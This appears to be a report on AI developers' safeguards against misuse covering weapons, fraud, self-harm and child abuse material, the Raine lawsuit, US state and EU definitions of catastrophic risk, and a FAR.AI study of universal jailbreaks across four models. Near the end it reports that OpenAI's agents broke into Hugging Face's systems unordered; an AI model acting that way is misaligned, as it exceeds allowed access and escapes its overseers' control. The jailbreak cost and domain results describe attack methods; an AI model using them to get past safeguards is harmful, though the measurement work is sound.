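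But it is equally impossible to rule out that AI raises the yearly chance of the biological attack by 7 in 100,000, in which case the expected deaths rise to 70 a year. The assumed 10% rise in deaths from guns and bombs has no better support. Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, claims that chatbots are making mass shootings worse and points to the Florida case, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026). Individual cases can show that attackers use chatbots, but not how many of the attacks would have failed or never started without chatbots. They also leave out people who gave up because a chatbot refused to help them.

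Even if the objection is right about total harm, developers shouldn't necessarily build a hardened classifier for guns. A content filter would prevent little harm when the dangerous question looks like a hunter's and the answer is public. The objection is a better argument for spending more on account monitoring, specialist reviewers and contacts with police. It also supports training models to stop encouraging users who keep returning to violent fantasies, which could reduce attempts without withholding facts about guns.

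### Where company policies leave high-yield explosives

Among common weapons, high-yield explosives, which can bring down a building, are closest to the domains with the strongest safeguards. FAR.AI groups explosives with CBRN weapons under the label CBRNE, for threats that could cause mass casualties. But neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's has an explosives threshold that would require stronger safeguards if a new model became much better at designing large bombs.

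Guns and explosives fall under general usage rules instead. At the time of the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI prohibited people from using its services to harm themselves or others, including by developing or using weapons. This rule covers both pistols and truck bombs. OpenAI can ban accounts that break it, but an answer is stopped only if the model refuses or another safeguard blocks it. OpenAI didn't respond when the Las Vegas Review-Journal asked whether it would change its policy after the explosion.

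Developers could reasonably treat large bombs more strictly than guns, because bombs can kill more people at once and detailed instructions for assembling one have fewer innocent uses than questions about firearms do. A developer could build a narrow safeguard that covers those instructions but not questions about buying and storing commercial explosives. However, the instructions are already in circulation, so the safeguard would mainly hinder attackers who need a model to correct their mistakes. It probably would not have stopped the Las Vegas attacker, who asked about products he could buy legally.

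## Fraud, self-harm and child sexual abuse material

Scammers, people in despair and people looking for sexual images of children use AI products every day, whereas shootings and bombings are rare enough that investigators can study each one. Developers handle these three groups' requests very differently. They allow most requests that could help with a scam and look for the accounts behind the scams. They try to keep suicidal users talking and direct them to help. They refuse outright to produce sexual material about children.

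### Fraud

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the American public, received just over a million complaints. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts the reported losses at $20.877 billion. Fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of that, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It received 22,364 of them (about 2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (about 4% of all losses).

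The AI figure could be too low or too high. Someone who answers a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, so the FBI probably misses many cases. But some of the victims it counted would have lost their money to a message written by a person. The average loss in the AI complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This may be because AI makes scams more effective, or because people notice AI mostly in elaborate schemes that take more money anyway.

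The Consumer Federation of America tries to correct for unreported crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the federation's estimate of true losses in 2025 as $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have scaled everything up by the same factor. Its AI figure therefore adds little to the FBI's count beyond an assumption about under-reporting.

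Even the federation's total for all online crime is below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. Fraud is also harder to reverse than the example of a frozen bank transfer suggests. More than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, and victims usually have no bank that can cancel such a payment.

Developers' own reports describe AI mainly as a writing and translation aid for existing kinds of scam. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude's help with romance scams. In October, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Both companies can count only the misuse they recognise, but OpenAI's estimate suggests that blocking all requests about scams would turn away more potential victims than scammers.

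The FBI's list of methods also includes fake social profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Safeguards on a chatbot's text output can't stop someone from cloning a voice with a different tool.

### Why fraud detection looks at accounts

A scammer's letter about a blocked card can use the same words as a real bank's, because the lie is about who is sending it. As with persuasion campaigns, investigators therefore learn more from accounts than from single requests. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and scammers are twice as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request, then an account that makes one such request still has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being fraudulent. After 14 independent signals of the same strength, the chance is better than even, because doubling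 the odds 14 times multiplies them by 16,384. Real signals overlap, so investigators would need more of the weak ones. But some signals are much stronger, such as 20 accounts that share a payment card, or the same love letter addressed to 50 people.

This method finds scammers only after they have sent some messages. The developer can read the letters but can't trace the payments, and the victim's bank, which can see an unusual transfer, has no access to the conversation that led to it.

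### When the user is the person at risk

The hardened safeguards for biology and cyber are designed for an attacker who wants to harm other people and will work to get past a block. In self-harm cases, the user is usually the person in danger and may not be trying to evade safeguards. Banning a scammer's account is sensible, but banning this user's account, or giving a bare refusal, could cut off the only place where he talks about his thoughts.

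OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress, and OpenAI warns that the figure may change materially as its methods improve.

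As with suspected gunmen, a monitor sensitive enough to find most of these users would also flag many people by mistake. Those mistakes would be intolerable if each flag led to a police visit, but they do little harm to most people if the model only answers more carefully and offers a helpline number. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for gentle measures and require stronger evidence for intrusive ones.

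### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him practical help. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company did not end the conversation because it put engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). According to the family, OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. If so, the company was more willing to protect publishers, who could sue it, than users in distress.

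OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's response that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company also accused him of breaking its terms, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

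Both sides' accounts of the chats could be partly true. Over months of conversation, a model can recommend help a hundred times and still sometimes give dangerous answers. The argument about terms of service would be stronger against a fraudster, because forbidding a child to ask about suicide does little to protect one who is already thinking about it.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. The plaintiffs all claim that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco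 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Oregon followed in November with a demand for at least $2 billion.

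### What OpenAI has added since

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Fable 5's fallback does almost the reverse, giving a flagged biologist a weaker model, because a suspected attacker should get a less useful answer, while a person in crisis needs a better one.

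OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including safety notifications to parents. It also announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted person for ChatGPT to alert. It barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, which only works if the company knows which users are minors. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and account details. Oregon alleges that these checks left large gaps. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), the state claims that until August 2026 children under 13 could open accounts without any age check.

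Changes to the model itself are harder to judge. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who rated answers about mental health agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as acceptable is partly a matter of opinion. A developer can't write as precise a rule for these conversations as for requests for a weapons recipe.

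OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy introduced by May 2026. A separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. An ordinary question can then get a more cautious answer if the same person wrote about suicide the day before. OpenAI reports that safe responses to self-harm improved by 39% in tests across several conversations, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell how often the model still fails.

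An outside test by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, produced much less favourable results. The group tried more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response on ChatGPT for Teens, the version for users aged 13 to 18. Oregon's lawyers cite its finding that the product offered no helpline, professional or other medical resource in response to 25% of them. Both results can be right, because neither set of prompts is a sample of ordinary use.

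None of these tests measures whether fewer people come to harm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend real-world trials of models' effects on mental health, with models released gradually, as new medicines are. Their statement of research priorities had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

### Why developers block child sexual abuse material so strictly

A single image of child sexual abuse meets neither of OpenAI's severity thresholds, but developers forbid this material without exception.

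Each instance of child sexual abuse material is grave. An image of a real child being abused is a record of a crime, and every new copy wrongs the victim again. A synthetic image can show a real child's face, an abuser can use it for blackmail, and it can waste the time of police searching for a child in danger.

The law also leaves developers little choice about child sexual abuse material. In the United States, making or possessing such images is a serious crime, and online companies must report apparent cases they learn of to a national clearinghouse. No similar rule prohibits a company from producing a persuasive letter that a customer later uses in a scam.

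Strict safeguards also block few legitimate requests, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask for such an image. The term for wrongly blocked requests in the formula for a safeguard's value is therefore close to zero, so the safeguard is worth having even if it prevents only a modest amount of harm. Survivors, therapists, teachers and police officers do need to discuss abuse, but a model can help them without producing sexual content about a child. This lets developers distinguish fairly clearly between discussing abuse and depicting it, whereas they have no similarly clear way to tell a chemist's request from a poisoner's.

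Mistakes are uncommon but can be terrible for the person affected. A parent who uploads a photograph of a child's rash for medical advice could face a police investigation if a system misclassifies it as abuse material. Blocking a request does little harm, but reporting a person is not necessarily safe, so human reviewers are worth paying for at the reporting stage.

Developers and online platforms detect known abuse images by computing a digital fingerprint of each file and comparing it with a list of fingerprints from confirmed abuse material, so nobody has to circulate the images. The fingerprints can be designed to still match after small changes such as resizing, but they can't match an image that has just been generated. To detect new material, they also use classifiers that examine what users request and what the model produces. Developers can also filter abuse images out of the training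 data, which makes it harder for a model to learn to create them.

Bengio and colleagues consider the science here comparatively mature, and they blame much of the remaining problem on slow adoption and a lack of common standards. They also report a steep rise in incidents involving sexual abuse material and "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. Publicly downloadable models make this worse because anyone can remove their safeguards.

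A developer has a reason not to commit a wrong itself, even when someone else will commit it, and an expected-harm calculation leaves that reason out. If a company's own product made child sexual abuse images, hardly anyone would accept the argument that blocking them was pointless because offenders would use other models anyway.

### What separates the three harms

| | Usual victim | Cost of blocking the subject | Position of the developer in law | Main response |
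|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone the scammer contacts | High, because businesses and potential victims ask similar questions | Drafting an ordinary letter is usually lawful | Find and ban accounts |
| Self-harm | The user | High, because a person in crisis may lose support | Courts are still considering what OpenAI owed its users | Careful answers, helplines, alerts to family |
| Child sexual abuse material | A child, often one who never used the product | Very low | Making or possessing the images is a crime | Block, and report apparent cases |

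Developers treat child sexual abuse material much more strictly than fraud or self-harm. Frequency can't explain the difference, because all three harms occur every day. Neither can the loss per event, because a death by suicide is as final as any other loss. But blocking every mention of suicide could leave people in danger without help.

The choice of safeguard also depends on who could be harmed. A child in an abuse image hasn't consented and can't protect herself by changing a setting. An adult who confides in a chatbot has some right to privacy and to make his own decisions, which is a reason to let him choose his trusted contact. A 15-year-old has a weaker claim to both, and a parent has a claim too. Most bioweapon safeguards don't need these distinctions because they protect the general public.

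### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers argued in 2023 that talk of hypothetical AI catastrophes distracts from the harm AI products already do. Applied to safeguards, the criticism is that companies pay experts to spend thousands of hours attacking a biology safeguard while a chatbot for teenagers fails to offer a helpline number. The UK AI Security Institute found that companies had focused most of their work against jailbreaks on biological misuse, which gives the critics some support.

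Defenders of prioritizing catastrophes can reply that the two kinds of harm need different tools and separate budgets. A virologist who tests biology safeguards would be little help in judging an answer to a suicidal teenager, and a pathogen classifier won't detect a network of romance scammers. Bengio and colleagues' account of child safety partly supports this reply, because more research money would not by itself make companies adopt existing methods. But the account also strengthens the complaint about priorities, because companies have less excuse for neglecting existing methods than for failing to invent new ones.

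The reply is more convincing for specialists than for other resources, because both kinds of safeguard draw on the same engineers, computing and managers' time. Some tools also overlap. OpenAI developed its notes about earlier warning signs for cases of self-harm and violence, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks from AI did not make participants less worried about its immediate harms. Attention to one may therefore take less away from the other than critics fear. But the experiments measured public opinion, and a company with a fixed number of engineers faces a harder trade-off than a reader does.

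Evidence about spending and staffing is thin, and the public figures are hard to compare. OpenAI says more than 170 clinicians supported its mental health research over a few months in 2025, but not how many hours they worked. The money that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab goes to an outside institution, so it is weak evidence of how they spend their internal budgets. Anthropic moved people from other teams to work on Fable 5's safeguards, which may have reduced work on everyday harms, depending on which teams they left. The state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power. Even if true, that wouldn't show how the company divided the rest between catastrophic and everyday harms. The lawsuits could produce better evidence, because plaintiffs can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over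 its internal records.

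## How laws define the risks that count

The wrongful-death suits concern what a developer owed to people who have died. Legislators have begun to set duties before harm occurs, so they have had to define which risks a developer must manage. The European Union names four risks and gives developers a method for finding others. California, New York and Illinois share one definition, which combines a minimum amount of harm with a short list of ways a model could cause it.

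### The European Union's four named risks

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of meeting those duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

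- **CBRN weapons:** enabling attacks or accidents with them.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks that its model could create. The Code suggests topics to consider, including economic security, public mental health and child sexual abuse material. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that use the model.

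Six more characteristics count towards including a risk: it grows as models become more capable, it grows as they reach more people, it can materialise faster than anyone can respond, it can set off other risks, it is difficult or impossible to reverse, and a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

| Criterion | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
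| Irreversibility | A contributing characteristic | Absent |
| Counterfactual uplift | Risk specific to advanced capabilities, and lower "barriers to entry" for CBRN and cyber attackers | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and no liability for public information |
| Attacker pool | Number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, as a source of risk | Absent |
| Substitution | Developers may study what rival models can do | Mostly absent |

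Speed is not one of the five criteria, although it resembles the "instantaneous" half of OpenAI's last criterion. Asymmetric impact concerns how much damage each attacker can do, while the attacker pool concerns how many people might attempt the harm, so the two criteria don't conflict. A contagious pathogen scores high on asymmetry and low on the number of likely attackers, and fraud does the reverse.

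OpenAI's test is stricter than the Code's because a risk must meet every criterion. The Code does not weight its six contributing characteristics or set a minimum number, so two careful companies could apply it to the same model and produce different lists of risks. The Code limits this problem by naming four risks in advance, which also stops a company from using its own analysis to drop an inconvenient one.

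The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities probably excludes most everyday fraud, since a much older model can write a convincing fake letter from a bank. The experts who chaired the drafting wanted the Commission to apply this requirement firmly. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

### California's definition

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American state law on the safety of the most advanced models, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to a bill he had vetoed the year before.

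The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- It provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon.
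- It commits a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft set the casualty figure at more than 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. Both figures are far below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The final law also excludes falls in share value, so a cyberattack that cut a company's market value by $5 billion would not qualify because of that loss alone.

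California's definition covers a model that helps a person with a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It may therefore exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model through each stage, even if he could never have managed the attack alone. The EU Code covers models that enable such attacks, whether a person or the model directs them. Developers' cyber safeguards are aimed largely at human attackers, so California's definition does little to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened them.

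### An uplift test in legal form

SB 53's definition of risk excludes risks from information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot). The California Legislature added this exclusion late in the bill's passage. It makes counterfactual uplift a legal condition, meaning that a risk from information counts only if the model adds to what people could already get from those other sources.

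But the exclusion depends on whether information is already available elsewhere, not on what people can do with it, which is what an uplift trial measures. Suppose the facts needed for one step of a weapon are scattered across 40 papers, and a model assembles them into a single procedure and corrects the user's mistakes. Every fact was public, but the procedure arguably was not available in a substantially similar form. A court would have to decide how much rearrangement is enough for the exclusion not to apply. This matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all responded to the alarming biology transcripts of April 2026 by pointing to public information.

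Under the exclusion, a developer cannot defend its model's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one, since the rival's chatbot is also a foundation model. Without this limit, once one company released a dangerous ability, every later company could use that release as an excuse. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline has much the same effect as this limit.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. The original covered only models that had cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version follows California's law on which models it covers. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has the same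 casualty and damage figures, three routes to harm and exclusion for public information as California's law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature, contains California's definition almost word for word (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The states differ more on procedure.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
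|---|---|---|---|
| Final text signed | September 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (engrossed bill) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
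| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will operate the same models everywhere. If so, the national standard now shares any gap in California's definition.

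### A bomb and a fraud

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to help him build a conventional bomb that kills 20 people. None of the three state laws would count this as catastrophic, partly because they require more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined. But the attack would fall outside the definition even if it killed 500 people, because a conventional bomb is not a CBRN weapon, the man made the decisions himself, and the model did not escape anyone's control. If he had packed the bomb with radioactive material on the model's expert advice, the attack would count once casualties passed 50.

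A company following the EU Code would probably leave out conventional explosives too. They are not among the four risks listed in the Code, and older models and websites can supply much of the same help in building them. The company could still add them if its newest model made very large bombs much easier to build.

Suppose human scammers use an AI model to write letters for a fraud campaign that takes $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, or $2 billion in total. The state laws do not count this campaign, because they count theft only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

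If a model runs the whole campaign unsupervised, its conduct could be "theft by false pretense", which the definition includes. To count, the campaign would also have to be a "single incident", a phrase that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave undefined. A prosecutor could argue that it was one because one system was carrying out one plan. The developer could reply that there were 200,000 separate thefts, the largest worth $10,000. Even on the prosecutor's reading, few frauds would be big enough. The $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for all of 2025 would fall short of the threshold even if a single system had caused them all.

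The fraud is more likely to count in Europe. The Code does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and its definition of harmful manipulation includes deceiving large populations with personalised messages. A campaign could fit that definition if it depended on an advanced model's skill at deceiving each victim over many exchanges, but probably not if it sent everyone the same letter.

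Each law defines the kind of event it covers, but its duties apply to the risks of such events, so a developer has to consider those risks before anything happens. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed or sickened 22 people, too few to meet the state threshold, but a model that could help someone make anthrax would still pose a catastrophic risk if a larger attack were foreseeable.

### What developers have to do

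The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In California, such a developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about those risks.

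None of this requires a developer to build a classifier to guard against biological misuse, or any other hardened safeguard. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company could comply by honestly describing a weak safeguard.

The law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which makes the company's promises enforceable. If it promises a hardened safeguard for biological weapons and releases a model without one, the attorney general can sue. This gives outsiders some protection against a company that quietly abandons a commitment, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep commitments vague. The penalty is small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it.

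The EU Code comes closer to requiring hardened safeguards. Signatories agree to use safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, and to test whether people can get round them. They may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can choose among the Code's measures, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, or limiting access to vetted users.

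For each of the four named risks, a signatory must also define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The Code allows other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI's published framework seems to conflict with this rule because it has no tiers for manipulation, one of the four, although it is a public summary of a fuller document.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. These reviews do not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to decide separately to add conventional explosives or large-scale fraud.

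### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first major test of SB 53 exposed a gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without a human ordering the attack, which is close to what the law's definition describes. But there is no sign that the attack hurt anyone or did $1 billion in damage. Legislators had also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply to the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

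California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to compliance with California laws in general and does not cite SB 53. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes OpenAI as saying it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems and notified the affected organisations. A subpoena only compels a company to hand over information, and Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* stresses that investigators had not found a violation. The same article reports that Florida, which has no equivalent of SB 53, asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without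 outside oversight.

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws were still weeks from taking effect.

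## Whether blocked attackers turn to other models or other weapons

An attacker blocked by one model may take the same questions to another model or choose a different weapon. If another model helps him equally well, the safeguard blocks a smaller share of the harm. If he changes weapons, the safeguard prevents the attack he first planned, but the harm from the new attack reduces its benefit. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois mostly left such substitution out of their definitions of catastrophic risk, so their laws give developers little reason to consider it.

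### The same jailbreaks on four models

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker could gain by switching between models. Timm and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks against four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI).

The team assembled 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known parts. Software combined the parts at random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains, half of them technical questions that experts had reviewed and half simpler questions with an obvious harmful purpose. To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on 8 requests per domain, then tried the promising ones on 24, and used all 72 only for those that passed both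 rounds. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

None of the combinations was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the red-teamer's were universal in at least one domain, compared with 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three-quarters of the red-teamer's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, although the red-teamer had not designed them for any particular model.

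The random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on the other two models, where Timm and colleagues calculate that someone using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,200, if a universal jailbreak exists. This statistical lower bound would rise if the team kept searching without success. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

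The differences between domains were almost as large as those between companies. The costs in the next table are not comparable with the averages above because they come from a second calculation, which assumes that the attacker tests each jailbreak cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success. The other columns show how often each company's systems rejected a direct, expert-reviewed request before the model wrote anything.

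| Domain | Cost, Grok 4.5 | Cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rejected, Fable 5 | Rejected, GPT-5.6 Sol | Rejected, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rejected, Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | 100% | 81% | 97% | 81% |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 100% | 3% | 3% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
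| Cyber | $206 | $581 | 100% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

All four companies rejected most biology requests before the model began to write, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of their models. Outside biology, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected almost nothing at this stage. GPT-5.6 Sol let nearly all the chemistry requests through to the model but still yielded no universal jailbreak, so its other layers of protection must have worked.

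FAR.AI had also tested Grok 4.3, the previous version. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number of universal combinations stayed about the same or rose. SpaceXAI seems to have improved its safeguards for biology but not for the other domains.

### Why one company's safeguard depends on the others

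In July 2026, an attacker who wanted help with a pathogen would probably have gained little by switching among these four models, while one who wanted help with a chemical weapon could have gained a lot. A company's biology safeguard is therefore more useful than its chemistry safeguard in one respect, because its rivals also guard against biological misuse.

Suppose an attacker tries four equally capable models until one helps him. If three companies harden their models but the fourth doesn't, their safeguards don't stop him. If the fourth company then hardens its model too, that last safeguard prevents the attack. Each company can therefore argue that its own safeguard is useless while another model stays weak, and OpenAI's marginal-risk clause allows a version of that argument. To address this, FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every developer, based on defences that some companies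 already use.

In practice, the early safeguards still prevent some harm, because the model with weaker safeguards may be less capable and takes time to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which the attacker may find a vulnerable model, give up and do something less severe, or attract enough attention for security staff to catch him. In a hypothetical case where each of the four companies has an independent 20% chance of noticing him, at least one will notice him 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Noticing him helps little if that company only closes his account, because he can continue at the others. It helps much more if the company warns its rivals or the police.

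### What the July results leave open

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Such attacks cost more to run but can work better against the most robust models. The result therefore shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common, cheap attacks, but it is little evidence of how they would fare against a skilled team with months to spend.

The results for biology are also less certain than the zeros suggest. An automated system judged whether each jailbreak had worked, and when people checked a sample, it had missed 33% of the successful biology answers, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of the successes for every jailbreak, even one that worked on all the biology requests would score 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't have been that evenly spread, because the same system identified the 10 universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. The safeguards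 for biology are probably stronger than the others, as the early rejections also suggest, but the search may have missed some jailbreaks.

The team checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. A novice gains little from a detailed but wrong procedure, as the 2025 laboratory trial showed.

All four companies have released newer models since July, so their ranking may have changed. The security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* place SpaceXAI's newer Grok 4.7 third, though they are not specific to weapons. The protection that looked best in July may also be weaker than it seemed. In December, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under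 sustained pressure.

### Models that anyone can download

An attacker can also avoid hosted models by using an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own or rented computers. The developer can't read the user's conversations with that copy, ban the user, or fix or recall the copy.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's own safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as much easier to remove than those of closed models. Many users lack the skill or any reason to do this, so the report focuses on highly motivated attackers. But an attacker may not need the skill, because people had already altered numerous open-weight models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

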